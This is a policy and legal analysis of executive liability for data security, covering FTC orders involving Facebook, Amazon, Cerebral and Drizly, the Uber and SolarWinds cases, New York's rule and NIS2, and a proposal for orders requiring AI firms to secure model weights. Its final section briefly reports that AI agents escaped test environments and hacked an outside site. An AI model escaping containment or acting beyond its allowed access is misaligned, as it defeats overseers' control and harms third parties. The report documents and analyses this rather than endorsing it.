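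Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, said the FTC had no legal power to remove Zuckerberg from control of Facebook, so it had put "speed bumps" in his way. She added that a culture of compliance starts with top management. She voted to make the head of one of the world's largest companies attend to privacy four times a year. That vote is hard to reconcile with her later view, in the Drizly case, that companies are better placed than regulators to decide which risks deserve a chief executive's regular attention. She could have replied that Facebook had already broken one order, while Drizly had never been under one.

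Slaughter would have taken both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court* reported that she did not expect the settlement to deter Facebook, and that she objected to how little the public would learn from it. Facebook's share price had risen when news of the fine leaked, which supports her view that the fine, at least, would not deter the company.

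Chopra thought the FTC already had enough evidence to charge Zuckerberg. He relied mainly on these facts and reports:

- Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60 percent of the shareholder votes, and Chopra found it hard to imagine that anyone had made the key decisions without him.
- In 2014 Zuckerberg publicly promised that apps would stop collecting data about users' friends. Facebook went on allowing it for some developers until 2018.
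- A former Facebook employee had told a newspaper that at one time the company could not ban an app without Zuckerberg's personal approval.

This does not prove that Zuckerberg knew Facebook was violating the order, and the claim about app bans came from the press. But it was a good reason to question him before giving up the claims against him. The settlement instead released Facebook's officers and directors from all claims that they had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, and from every consumer protection claim against them that the FTC knew of by then. Chopra could not find another FTC order with a release this broad. He noted that, under the Justice Department's own guidelines, its lawyers should preserve claims against individuals if they settle with a company first.

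Chopra called the certification "laudable, but limited". Since 2002, chief executives of listed companies have had to certify their accounts, and accountants have detailed standards for judging their accuracy. Facebook's order, by contrast, mostly requires the company to document privacy risks and lets it decide which are acceptable. Zuckerberg can therefore truthfully certify a program that protects users poorly. Duty E of the Drizly order, on safeguards, is similarly vague, but that order also sets deadlines for tests.

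Chopra also accused the FTC of holding small firms to a different standard. The agency had recently charged the people behind ClixSense and i-Dressup. On the same day as the Facebook settlement, it announced a settlement with Alexander Nix, the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, that restricted how he could do business.

The FTC has since tried to reopen the Facebook order, again with the company as the only respondent. In January 2025 the agency rejected several objections from Meta (formerly Facebook), according to the *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

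### The Amazon ruling

The Amazon case concerned Prime subscriptions rather than security, but it produced a judge's ruling on the personal liability of executives at a very large company, which none of the FTC's data security settlements could do. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed up millions of people for Prime without their consent and had knowingly made it hard to leave. On one version of a checkout page, customers could avoid joining only by clicking a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". To cancel online, a member had to confirm the decision on three separate pages, a process Amazon's staff called Iliad.

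The FTC sued Amazon and three of its executives under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. The executives were Neil Lindsay, who was in charge of Prime from 2017 to 2021; Jamil Ghani, the vice president for Prime since October 2019; and Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president who took direct charge of Prime in November 2021. The FTC did not name Amazon's chief executive as a defendant.

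On 17 September 2025, five days before the trial began, Judge John Chun ruled that the FTC had to prove both parts of the usual test for personal liability. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) required it to show knowledge or reckless indifference as well as authority to control Prime.

The evidence that Lindsay and Ghani had authority over Prime came largely from Amazon, which had told the FTC that they were among the people "most responsible for any decisions" about joining and canceling. The evidence that they knew of the problems came from internal documents. Lindsay knew that changes to an enrollment button had reduced accidental sign-ups. A memo to Ghani stated that some members did not know they had signed up, and both men received a long memo on the problems with enrollment and cancellation. Chun concluded that no reasonable jury could clear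 them of personal liability for Amazon's alleged violations.

Lindsay and Ghani's liability still depended on Amazon's. Chun had already found that Amazon committed one violation by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms of Prime. By the logic of his ruling, Lindsay and Ghani were liable for that too. He left other questions to the jury, including whether Amazon offered a simple way to cancel.

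The executives raised defenses that managers at almost any large company could raise. They said they had never believed the sign-up process was deceptive. Chun answered that nothing else in the record supported their testimony, and that their close involvement and the reports they received were enough. They said that several teams shared authority over Prime, and he replied that the FTC did not have to show that one person had sole control. They also argued that the disputed pages predated their time in charge. Chun saw no reason someone who ran an unlawful practice for years should escape liability because somebody else had started it.

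Drizly gave its executive the GitHub access while Nick Rellas was chief executive, and other staff managed such accounts from day to day. Neither fact would have helped Cory Rellas much before a judge who reasoned as Chun did. But Chun's ruling does not bind other judges, and Amazon's settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it.

### Why Grandinetti's case was different

Grandinetti outranked Ghani, and the evidence against him was weaker. Chun accepted that the FTC had evidence of Grandinetti's authority. Grandinetti expected the Prime team to consult him on major enrollment changes, and the staff treated his "guidance" as binding. He was also required to attend a March 2019 meeting about customers who had joined Prime without realizing it. Everyone at such a meeting at Amazon had to read the same document, so his attendance was evidence of what he knew.

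However, Prime did not report directly to Grandinetti until late 2021, and about 30,000 people worked under him. When the FTC's lawyers questioned him under oath, they did not ask any questions that would have shown he was involved in decisions about cancellation. Chun thought a reasonable jury could decide either way and left the question for trial.

This gives some support to Wilson's argument that heads of large companies are far from the practices the FTC investigates. Chun treated the size of Grandinetti's job as a reason to doubt that he was closely involved. That doubt would matter less if the FTC wanted only an order about future conduct, for which authority to control is normally enough. Chun did not consider that possibility separately, because the FTC was also seeking money.

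### What Lindsay and Ghani agreed to

The parties settled on the fourth day of trial, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty, since the 2010 subscription law allows penalties for a first violation. Lindsay and Ghani paid nothing. Grandinetti left the case with no obligations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*.

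The same court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), which the FTC announced as a historic order with Amazon, Lindsay and Ghani, requires very little of the two men. Only one of its rules on selling subscriptions names them. That rule requires clear disclosure of Prime's terms before anyone takes a customer's billing details, and failing to do so is the violation that Chun had already found. The other rules cover Amazon's officers and employees generally, so they apply to both men while they work there.

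The order lasts ten years for Amazon but only three for Lindsay and Ghani, and it covers only Prime in the United States and any program that replaces it. If Ghani left to run a streaming service, the order would not apply to its cancellation page, though the general law would. The order does not require him to tell the FTC about a new job. It may have changed nothing in practice for Lindsay, because he had moved to Amazon's health business in 2021.

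Orrick's *Amazon Ruling Marks New Era of Personal Liability for Execs* (2025) took the ruling as a sign that senior officers at major corporations are at risk. That is a fair reading for executives who run a particular product and receive written reports of its problems, but the evidence does not extend it to chief executives, since the FTC named none and the most senior defendant escaped liability. Fortune (2025) quoted a former official who asked why the FTC had not finished the trial and argued that a jury verdict would probably have had more impact. A verdict would also have shown whether jurors were willing to blame Grandinetti.

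The settlement suggests that naming executives had support at the FTC under both parties' leadership. The agency brought the case under Khan, and three commissioners under Andrew Ferguson, her Republican successor, approved a settlement that kept two executives in the order. Ferguson's FTC could easily have dropped their names during negotiations, and Amazon would presumably have welcomed that.

### Cerebral and Kyle Robertson

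Cerebral offered mental health treatment online. In April 2024 the Justice Department sued the company and its founder, Robertson, on a referral from the FTC. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* named him "individually" and relied on both the FTC Act and a 2018 law against fraud in addiction treatment. The FTC's charges included failing to protect sensitive health data, and the case also concerned how hard it was for customers to cancel.

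Cerebral settled at once. It agreed to about $5.1 million in refunds and a $10 million penalty, but owed only $2 million of the penalty because it could not afford the rest, according to HIT Consultant. The settlement restricts how Cerebral may use and share patients' data. It does not cover Robertson, who had left in 2022. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that his departure was forced.

The FTC alleged that Robertson had "extensive personal involvement" in the teams and practices at issue. According to Fierce Healthcare, the agency announced that he had not agreed to settle and that a court would decide the charges against him.

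Two months later, the Justice Department's *United States Sues Telehealth Providers and Executives for Unfair and Deceptive Conduct* announced added claims against Alex Martelli, another former Cerebral executive, and against the telehealth companies Zealthy, Gronk and Bruno Health and their executive German Echeverry. According to HIT Consultant, Robertson founded these companies after Cerebral. The government alleged that Robertson and Martelli had directed deceptive practices and data security breaches at Cerebral.

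Telecare Aware reported later allegations that Zealthy had set up shell companies to get around payment processors and advertising platforms that had dropped it. Executives also allegedly bought Zealthy subscriptions with their own credit cards so that disputed charges would make up a smaller share of the company's sales.

This coverage does not include Robertson's defense, so the allegations against him are only one side of the argument. Becker's Hospital Review asked Zealthy and the executives for comment but printed no reply in *US sues telehealth companies*, and Cerebral declined to discuss the charges against him. None of these outlets reported a ruling on his liability. On 1 September 2026 the FTC's case page still listed the status as "Pending", but this is weak evidence of an active dispute because the agency also uses that label for Drizly, where only the order remains.

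If the allegations are true, Robertson is a better example than Adam Neumann of the executive Khan and Bedoya had in mind, one who leaves a company in trouble and starts another. His case also shows how late a personal order can come. He left Cerebral in 2022, and the government did not sue until 2024, when Zealthy was already in business or about to be. Even if he had settled together with Cerebral, duties like those in Provision VII would have come too late to shape how he set up Zealthy, though they could still have made him fix its data security afterward.

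### How the evidence compares with the case against Rellas

| Executive | Evidence of personal involvement | Court's view of it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg (Facebook) | Voting control, a public promise that the company did not keep, a press report that he approved app bans | None | No charge; certifies on Facebook's behalf |
| Lindsay and Ghani (Amazon) | Ran Prime and received written reports of unwanted sign-ups | Enough for personal liability if Amazon was liable | Three-year order limited to Prime |
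| Grandinetti (Amazon) | Senior authority over Prime, required at a meeting on unwanted sign-ups | A question for the jury | Left the case |
| Robertson (Cerebral) | Allegedly directed the practices | No reported ruling | No settlement reported |
| Rellas (Drizly) | Authority as chief executive, the 2018 incident, no senior security hire | None | Ten years of duties at future companies |

The FTC's public evidence against Rellas was the weakest of the group, yet his order reaches furthest. The complaint does not mention a memo to him, a meeting he attended or a decision he made about security. Under the test Chun applied, the FTC would have had to argue that the 2018 incident alone made Rellas recklessly indifferent to the danger, and it would probably have lost. It avoided having to make that argument by not seeking money from him.

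The kind of violation explains part of the difference. Someone at Amazon designed each enrollment page, tested it and reported the results, which left documents connecting the pages to Lindsay and Ghani. Neglected security leaves fewer documents, because often nobody made a decision. The most damaging document in such a case would be a warning that the chief executive ignored, such as a request from engineers for multifactor authentication. The FTC did not mention any such warning at Drizly.

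Facebook's certification could supply that kind of evidence. Zuckerberg has to review summaries of the company's privacy risks before signing it each quarter. If Facebook violates the order again, he will have trouble claiming that nobody told him about a problem in those summaries. The certification is a weak duty in itself, but the head of a large company who has to sign one will find it harder to remain ignorant, and ignorance was the executives' best defense in the Amazon case.

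Bargaining power probably accounts for some of the difference too. Facebook could offer billions of dollars and a new board committee. Amazon fought for two years and settled mid-trial. Rellas settled before the FTC had issued a complaint, and he had little to offer. This fits Chopra's charge of unequal treatment, but some of the cases have a more innocent explanation. The head of a small firm is usually the person closest to the decision, and at Amazon the FTC went after the executives responsible for Prime, not the chief executive.

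That explanation does not fit the Facebook case. Zuckerberg was chief executive and, by Chopra's account, took part in the decisions at issue, but the FTC still let him off without questioning him.

### Chief executives the FTC has not yet tested

No court has decided whether the FTC can bind the chief executive of a large company over poor security. The agency has a good legal argument that it can, since authority to control comes with the job. Judges have been more reluctant in other areas of law. A federal judge in California dismissed all the claims against Zuckerberg as a corporate officer in litigation over social media's effects on young users, according to ZwillGen, a law firm that hoped the FTC would take note. The FTC was not a party, so the ruling was not based on the agency's own test for individual liability, but it does suggest how a judge might react to a complaint based on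 little more than an executive's title.

The hardest case would be a chief executive who had appointed a qualified head of security, funded the work and read the reports, but whose company then lost data because of a risk the reports had described. That executive would have delegated properly by the standard of the Drizly complaint, but would have known more than Rellas did. A judgment against Robertson would not settle whether such an executive is personally responsible, because the government alleges that Robertson directed the practices himself.

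## Personal responsibility for security under other laws

The FTC usually imposes a personal order on an executive after a breach, and only if it decides to pursue that person. Two other American authorities have also acted after breaches, but against security chiefs, and for what they hid or said about security. Federal prosecutors convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, sued the security chief of the software company SolarWinds. New York's financial regulator and the European Union instead give the leaders of many companies duties that apply whether or not there has been a breach.

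### Joe Sullivan and the second Uber breach

Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, in 2015. The FTC was already investigating the company over a 2014 breach, in which a hacker found an AWS login key in code that anyone could read on GitHub. Sullivan helped Uber respond to the investigation, taking part in a presentation to FTC staff in March 2016 and testifying under oath that November.

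Ten days after his testimony, Uber's chief security officer learned that hackers had broken in again by the same route, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. This time they had found AWS keys in Uber's private code on GitHub, much as an intruder did at Drizly four years later. They took records on about 57 million users and drivers.

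Sullivan kept the breach from the FTC. Judge McKeown recounted in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025) that Sullivan and a group of staff tracked down the hackers, and that Uber paid them $100,000 to sign non-disclosure agreements and delete the data. The agreements presented the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and falsely stated that the hackers had taken no data.

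Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the hackers had just downloaded unencrypted files. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him that no data had been downloaded. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

A jury convicted Sullivan of two felonies in October 2022. One was obstructing the FTC's investigation, which carries up to five years in prison. The other was misprision, or concealing a felony that one knows someone else has committed, which carries up to three years, according to the Justice Department's (2020) indictment papers. The concealed felony was the hackers' break-in at Sullivan's own employer.

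### Why the crime was concealment

Neither offense depends on how well Uber protected its data. If Sullivan had reported the breach, he would have committed neither crime, even though Uber's security would have been just as poor. An executive at a company with excellent security could commit both by lying to investigators about a single theft.

The FTC dealt with the weak security separately. After it learned of the 2016 breach, it replaced its preliminary Uber settlement with a tougher one that had more reporting duties. The new order bound the company and named no executive.

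The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* reports that the prosecutor, Andrew Dawson, sought 15 months in prison and told the court that the case was best understood as obstruction of justice. In May 2023, Judge William Orrick instead sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. He also ordered 200 hours of community service, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). Orrick called the case an unusual "one-off" and warned that anyone who did the same in future should expect time in custody.

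On appeal, Sullivan argued that he might have had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether silence alone would have been a crime. Uber accepted that it had a duty to disclose the breach, and a person who willfully causes a company to break such a duty can be guilty even if the duty is not his own. The judges saw no realistic way the jury could have found that Sullivan withheld the information to obstruct the FTC without also finding that he had caused Uber's failure to disclose. An executive therefore cannot escape an obstruction charge by arguing that only the company had a duty to disclose.

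He also argued that the non-disclosure agreements had turned the hackers into authorized researchers, so there was no felony to conceal. The judges answered that Uber could not authorize the break-in after it had happened. They added that the jury could conclude from Sullivan's past work in a prosecutors' unit on computer hacking that he knew the break-in was a serious crime.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court on 12 March 2026, according to the Court's docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). He made a narrower argument, that the trial judge should have told jurors to look for a specific link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The justices denied the petition without comment on 29 June in the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026), so the conviction is final.

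Prosecutors could not have used these charges against Rellas on the facts the FTC alleged. The FTC did not accuse him of hiding the Drizly breach, and obstruction requires an official proceeding that the defendant knows about. The criminal cases and the FTC's orders therefore overlap very little. An executive risks an FTC order for neglecting security, even after admitting it, and risks prison for lying to investigators about a breach.

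### The SEC's case against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

SolarWinds sold software that companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. In December 2020 it announced that it was the target of a cyberattack, known as SUNBURST, that had lasted almost two years. Its share price fell by about 25 percent in two days.

The SEC (2023) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud, but did not charge the chief executive. It alleged that, from the company's stock market listing in October 2018, SolarWinds and Brown overstated the company's security and warned investors only of generic risks while knowing of specific ones. It sought civil penalties, repayment of any gains and a ban on Brown serving as an officer or director of a listed company.

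Much of the evidence against Brown came from his own warnings. In a 2018 presentation he described the company's critical assets as "in a very vulnerable state", and in another in 2019 he called access to important systems inappropriate. In June 2020 he wrote that internal systems were "not that resilient". The SEC alleged that he failed to fix these problems or, at times, to raise them high enough in the company.

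The FTC had no comparable evidence against Rellas. The two complaints are still awkward together, because the FTC faulted Rellas for having no senior person in charge of security, and Brown held that kind of job at his own company. A security chief who writes down a weakness gives the chief executive a chance to act on it, but also creates evidence that the security chief knew about it.

On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He let the SEC continue, against both SolarWinds and Brown, with its claim that a "Security Statement" on the company's website had misled investors about its passwords and access controls. This claim resembles the FTC's deception count against Drizly, although the SEC had to show that the statement misled investors rather than customers.

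Engelmayer rejected the SEC's claims over the company's general risk warnings and its announcement of the attack. He also refused to read the law on internal accounting controls as covering cybersecurity. If the SEC had won that argument, it could have treated weak security as a violation even at a company that had made no promises about it. The ruling left securities law applying mainly to what companies say about their security.

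In July 2025 the parties told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle, which still needed the SEC commissioners' approval (McGuireWoods, *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO*, 2025). But on 20 November 2025, before a jury had heard the remaining claim, the SEC dropped the whole case "with prejudice", meaning that it cannot bring the same claims again.

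The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* mentions the ruling on the motion to dismiss and says the agency was acting "in light of the foregoing" and at its own discretion. This does not explain why the agency had been ready to settle four months earlier, a year after that ruling. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) adds that the decision to dismiss did not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. Brown paid nothing and accepted no restrictions. Other security chiefs can take some comfort from the outcome, but no court overturned Engelmayer's ruling that a false security statement can support a fraud claim against an individual.

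### New York's yearly filing

New York's Department of Financial Services has had a cybersecurity rule for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses since 2017. The rule requires each company to file a statement about its compliance every year by 15 April. At first, either the chair of the board or a senior officer chosen by the company could sign it. An amendment in November 2023 required both the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer to sign, starting with the filing due in April 2024.

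They can either certify that the company materially complied with the rule during the previous calendar year, or acknowledge that it did not, list the sections it failed to meet and give a timetable for correcting the failures. A certification must be based on enough data and documents to demonstrate compliance, and the company must keep these for five years.

The signatures matter more because the New York rule is specific. Companies must appoint a security chief, review at least once a year who has access to their systems and, since November 2025, use multifactor authentication for almost anyone who logs in. Smaller companies are exempt from some of these requirements.

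If Drizly had been a large New York insurer with the same weaknesses, it would have broken the rule by having no security chief, by leaving the executive's unused access in place and, under the current version, by not requiring a second proof of identity. Each spring, Rellas would have had to admit these failures in writing or sign a false certification, whether or not anyone had stolen data. Zuckerberg's certification for Facebook works similarly, but its standards are much looser.

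The rule, however, sets no separate penalty for the people who sign. It leaves enforcement to the department's general powers, which the department has used mainly against companies. In August 2022 it fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million for failings in its cybersecurity and its controls on money laundering, and found that the company should not have certified its compliance. An executive who knowingly signed a false filing might also be open to prosecution under New York's criminal law, but one who relied honestly on a mistaken report probably would not be.

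### Management duties under NIS2

The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in December 2022, covers medium-sized and large organizations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and cloud computing. Article 20 requires members of an organization's "management body", in most companies the board or the top executives, to approve the organization's security measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training in cyber risk. National law must make it possible to hold members liable if the organization breaks its security obligations.

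NIS2 requires a management body to approve and oversee security measures itself, even if it hires a good security chief to design them. This is stricter than the FTC's complaint against Drizly, under which "properly" delegating security would have been enough.

The power to ban managers applies only to "essential" entities, broadly the larger organizations in the most critical sectors, and authorities can use it only as a last resort:

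1. The authority orders the company to fix a failing, and its ordinary enforcement measures do not work.
2. It sets a deadline for the company to act.
3. If the company misses the deadline, the authority can seek a temporary ban on the chief executive or legal representative exercising managerial functions there.
4. The ban ends once the company has done what the authority required.

A ban of this kind puts pressure on the company more than it punishes the manager. It applies only at the company that failed to comply, so a banned chief executive could immediately run another business. By contrast, Provision VII of the Drizly order applies to Rellas at later companies but never stopped him from working anywhere. NIS2 would not address Khan and Bedoya's concern about departing executives, except that it already covers many of the companies those executives might join.

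A European Drizly would probably fall under NIS2 as an online marketplace. Online marketplaces belong to the lower category of "important" entities, so the authorities could fine the company but could not seek to ban its chief executive. National law must set the maximum fine for an important entity to at least the higher of €7 million and 1.4 percent of its worldwide turnover. For an essential entity, the maximum must be at least the higher of €10 million and 2 percent.

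How much a manager personally risks depends on the country, because a directive takes effect through national laws. Under Germany's law, managers who neglect their duties are liable to their company for the resulting damage, according to the ordinary rules of company law. A board would therefore have to decide whether to bring a claim against its own executives, and boards are often reluctant to bring such claims.

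Many governments also missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting the directive. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully adopted it, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. National authorities have therefore had little time to use their powers over managers, and it is too early to judge whether the threat of a ban changes how boards behave.

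### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Who answers | For what | Must a breach come first? | Consequence for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order against Rellas | The chief executive | The company's poor security | No, but in practice one usually does | Ten years of security duties; civil penalties for violating the order |
| Prosecution of Sullivan | Whoever obstructs investigators or conceals the crime | Hiding a breach | For misprision, someone must have committed a felony; obstruction requires a pending proceeding | Up to five and three years in prison; Sullivan received probation and a fine |
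| SEC case against Brown | The security chief, with the company | Allegedly misleading investors about security | No, but the SEC sued after one | The SEC sought penalties and a ban, then dropped the case |
| New York's rule | The top executive and the security chief | A yearly statement on compliance | No | No separate penalty in the rule; fines have mainly fallen on companies |
| NIS2 | The management body | Approving and overseeing security measures | No | Liability under national law; at essential entities, a temporary ban for the chief executive |

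The standing rules have an advantage over the FTC's method because they also apply to companies that have not yet had a breach. But their personal consequences are either mild or mostly untried. Among these five approaches, only the prosecution of Sullivan has led to an individual's punishment, and that was for conduct that could not credibly be defended as a business decision.

### Whether the blame falls on security chiefs

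Before sentencing Sullivan, Orrick received 186 letters, at least one of them signed by more than 50 security chiefs. The writers defended Sullivan and warned of a chilling effect on the profession. Many feared prosecution for just doing their jobs.

Orrick thought the letter writers had misunderstood the facts, and he was right on the law, because neither charge applies to a security chief who reports a breach truthfully. But the writers had a better point about who else knew. The Record reported that Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, heard about the breach within hours. Sullivan later told him that the hackers had signed. Orrick called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he had not been charged, which Dawson declined to discuss.

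The offense may partly explain why Sullivan was charged and Uber's chief executive was not. Sullivan had testified to the FTC and approved Uber's statements to it, so prosecutors could compare what he said with what he knew. There is less evidence of that kind against a chief executive who leaves dealings with the regulator to others. Laws against false statements and obstruction will tend to apply to the people who deal with investigators, who on security matters are usually the security chief and the lawyers.

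Some evidence suggests that the cases changed behavior, though little of it concerns security itself. Sullivan's lawyer told the court that the prosecution had led companies to revise their policies and "err on the side of disclosure", even where the law was unsettled. None of the changes he described would have made a breach less likely. He was arguing for a lighter sentence, and a strong deterrent effect supported that argument, but his claim is plausible because the prosecution was about disclosure.

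Security chiefs have also looked for protection. In November 2024 Security Boulevard reported that the insurer Crum and Forster was offering them professional liability cover, because directors and officers policies often leave them out. If that is common, a chief executive may have better cover than a security chief named in the same lawsuit. When the SEC dropped its claims against Brown a year later, corporate security offices felt "a wave of relief", according to SecureWorld's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC*.

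Insurance and relief show that security chiefs took the risk seriously, but they don't show that data was better protected. The SolarWinds case may have encouraged security chiefs to put less in writing, because the SEC used Brown's presentations as evidence. That would hurt security, since a chief executive who never receives a written warning has less reason to pay for a repair and can more easily claim later not to have known about the problem.

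New York and the EU have partly corrected the imbalance by including the top executive in their rules. Under NIS2, security chiefs carry the management body's duties only if they belong to it, and the temporary ban applies at chief executive level. New York requires the chief executive and the security chief to sign the certification together, which exposes the security chief too but also provides some leverage. At his sentencing, Sullivan said he had been telling other security chiefs to demand transparency from their companies and to resign if nobody listened, and he acknowledged that many of them have less influence than he had. A security chief at a New York bank can refuse to sign before resorting to resignation, and the chief executive then has to fix the problem, admit it to the regulator or find someone else willing to sign.

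## Whether such orders could make AI executives answerable for model weights

The FTC wrote Provision VII, the clause about Rellas's other companies, for businesses that keep information about their customers. Frontier AI developers also keep such information, often for millions of people. But they most need to protect their model weights, which are company property, not customer records.

### What the Drizly clause would cover at a frontier developer

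Suppose an executive already bound by a copy of Provision VII becomes chief executive of a frontier developer with 50 million chatbot users. The company has 2,000 times as many consumers as the clause requires, so it is a Relevant Business. She has 180 days to ensure it has an information security program that covers names, email addresses, payment details and, most likely, users' chatbot conversations.

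The weights fall outside the program because Covered Information must come from or concern an individual consumer. A lawyer could argue that a thief who copies the weights also gets some personal information, since models sometimes reproduce names and phone numbers from their training data. The argument has some merit, but protection would then depend on what personal information a model had memorized. A developer that removed personal details from its training data would have a weaker duty to protect its weights, though their theft would be just as dangerous.

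Some of the nine duties might protect the weights by accident. The FTC order requires tests of a Relevant Business's "network and applications" and does not limit them to systems with customer data. Read literally, the order would extend the yearly simulated attack to the servers that hold the weights. An AI company could reply that the tests are meant to measure safeguards for Covered Information, so it may leave out a research network without customer data. This argument would work best for companies with better security, because a careful developer keeps its weights on a separate network.

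The part of the order that binds Drizly itself is a more useful guide. It requires the company to restrict and audit access to its private source code as well as its customer databases. Source code, like model weights, is company property, and the FTC protected it because an intruder had used Drizly's code to reach customer records. The agency can therefore make a company guard its own property if losing it exposes consumers to harm. The harm from stolen weights is less direct, because it depends on what the thief does with the model.

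### An order that would protect weights

An adapted order would first have to define what it protects. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has a definition close to California's. Its security provision applies only to "nonpublic" weights, which sensibly leaves out models that anyone may download. An order should also cover encryption keys and the copies that developers save during training, since a nearly finished model may be almost as useful to a thief as the final one.

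The number of consumers is the wrong trigger, because a new lab can train a powerful model before it has any customers. The FRONTIER Act counts a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so duties could begin before a finished model existed to steal. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, and the bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it. An order could avoid this problem by also applying to any model that the developer has judged capable of causing a catastrophe.

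Provision VII covers majority owners, but a founder can control a company through shares with extra votes while owning far less than half of it. An order adapted for AI companies should therefore refer to voting power.

The Drizly clause also ties safeguards to the "volume and sensitivity" of the information at risk. That suits customer records, because stealing half of them does less damage than stealing all of them. For weights, the standard should name the attackers the company has to stop and include measures a court can check, so that the order does not fail for vagueness as the order against LabMD did.

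A limit on outgoing data is one such measure, and a judge could easily find out whether a company had one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in less than half an hour. If the company capped outgoing traffic from the storage servers at 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, which would give security staff time to notice. A thief could compress the file first, with some loss of quality, so the cap would need to be lower to allow for that.

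The last change is to add an outside check, which Provision VII lacks. Such a check exposed the violation at the SpyFone founder's new businesses. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and an order could copy that rule. Assessors are a security risk because they learn where the defenses are weak, so they should work on the company's premises and leave technical details out of any version of their reports that the FTC might publish.

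In plain words, the adapted clause might read:

1. For ten years, these duties apply at any company where you are chief executive, control most of the votes, or are a senior officer responsible for security. They apply if the company has begun training a model above the computing threshold, has judged a model capable of causing a catastrophe, or stores the nonpublic weights of such a model.
2. Within 90 days, you must ensure that the company has a written program to prevent anyone from stealing or altering the weights.
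3. The program must be able to stop criminal groups and employees acting alone. It must also be designed to detect and delay attackers working for a government.
4. At a minimum, two people must approve any transfer of weights, the company must review every month who can reach them, and it must cap outgoing data from the servers that store them.
5. Every year, an assessor whom the FTC has approved must try to steal the weights and send the results to the agency.
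6. You must tell the FTC within 15 days if you learn that someone has gained unauthorized access to the weights.
7. If the board refuses to pay for something the program needs, you must tell the FTC within 14 days. If you asked for the money in writing, the refusal does not count as your violation.

The seventh item answers Wilson's objection that a board could make compliance impossible for Rellas. It would also warn the FTC before a theft, which nothing in the Drizly clause does. The fifth burdens the company most, and a board might hesitate to hire someone who came with such a duty. A respondent would fight hard to keep several of these items out of a settlement.

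### The violation the FTC would need first

The FTC needs a violation of Section 5 before it can put anyone under an order. The danger of a theft of model weights is not enough on its own.

Unfairness would be hard to prove. The intruder at Drizly took customers' information, so the injury to them was fairly direct. If someone stole model weights, the developer would be the first victim, and consumers would suffer only if somebody then used the model against them, for example to run scams.

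Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has objected to a case in which the developer was similarly removed from the harm. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he dissented in 2024 from an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that the FTC must prove substantial injury and should not penalize a developer because others could misuse a general tool. The agency later canceled the order under his leadership.

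Deception is a more promising ground. A developer that promised strong protection for its weights and did not provide it would have made a false statement, though the FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the agency can also enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in the fall of 2026.

The terms of an order must be reasonably related to the violation. If the FTC proved only that a company was careless with chat records, it would struggle to persuade a court to make the company's chief executive responsible for securing model weights for ten years. An executive could still agree to such a term in a settlement.

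### The FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI companies

The FTC opened a probe of AI companies in the summer of 2026. At the end of September, it said it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The probe reportedly concerns the handling of consumer data and the control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In one incident, OpenAI's agents escaped poorly sealed test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

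*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported in mid-October that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News and declined to comment further. Each 50-page demand covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too, but gave no details. The agency also said it would send demands to more organizations later.

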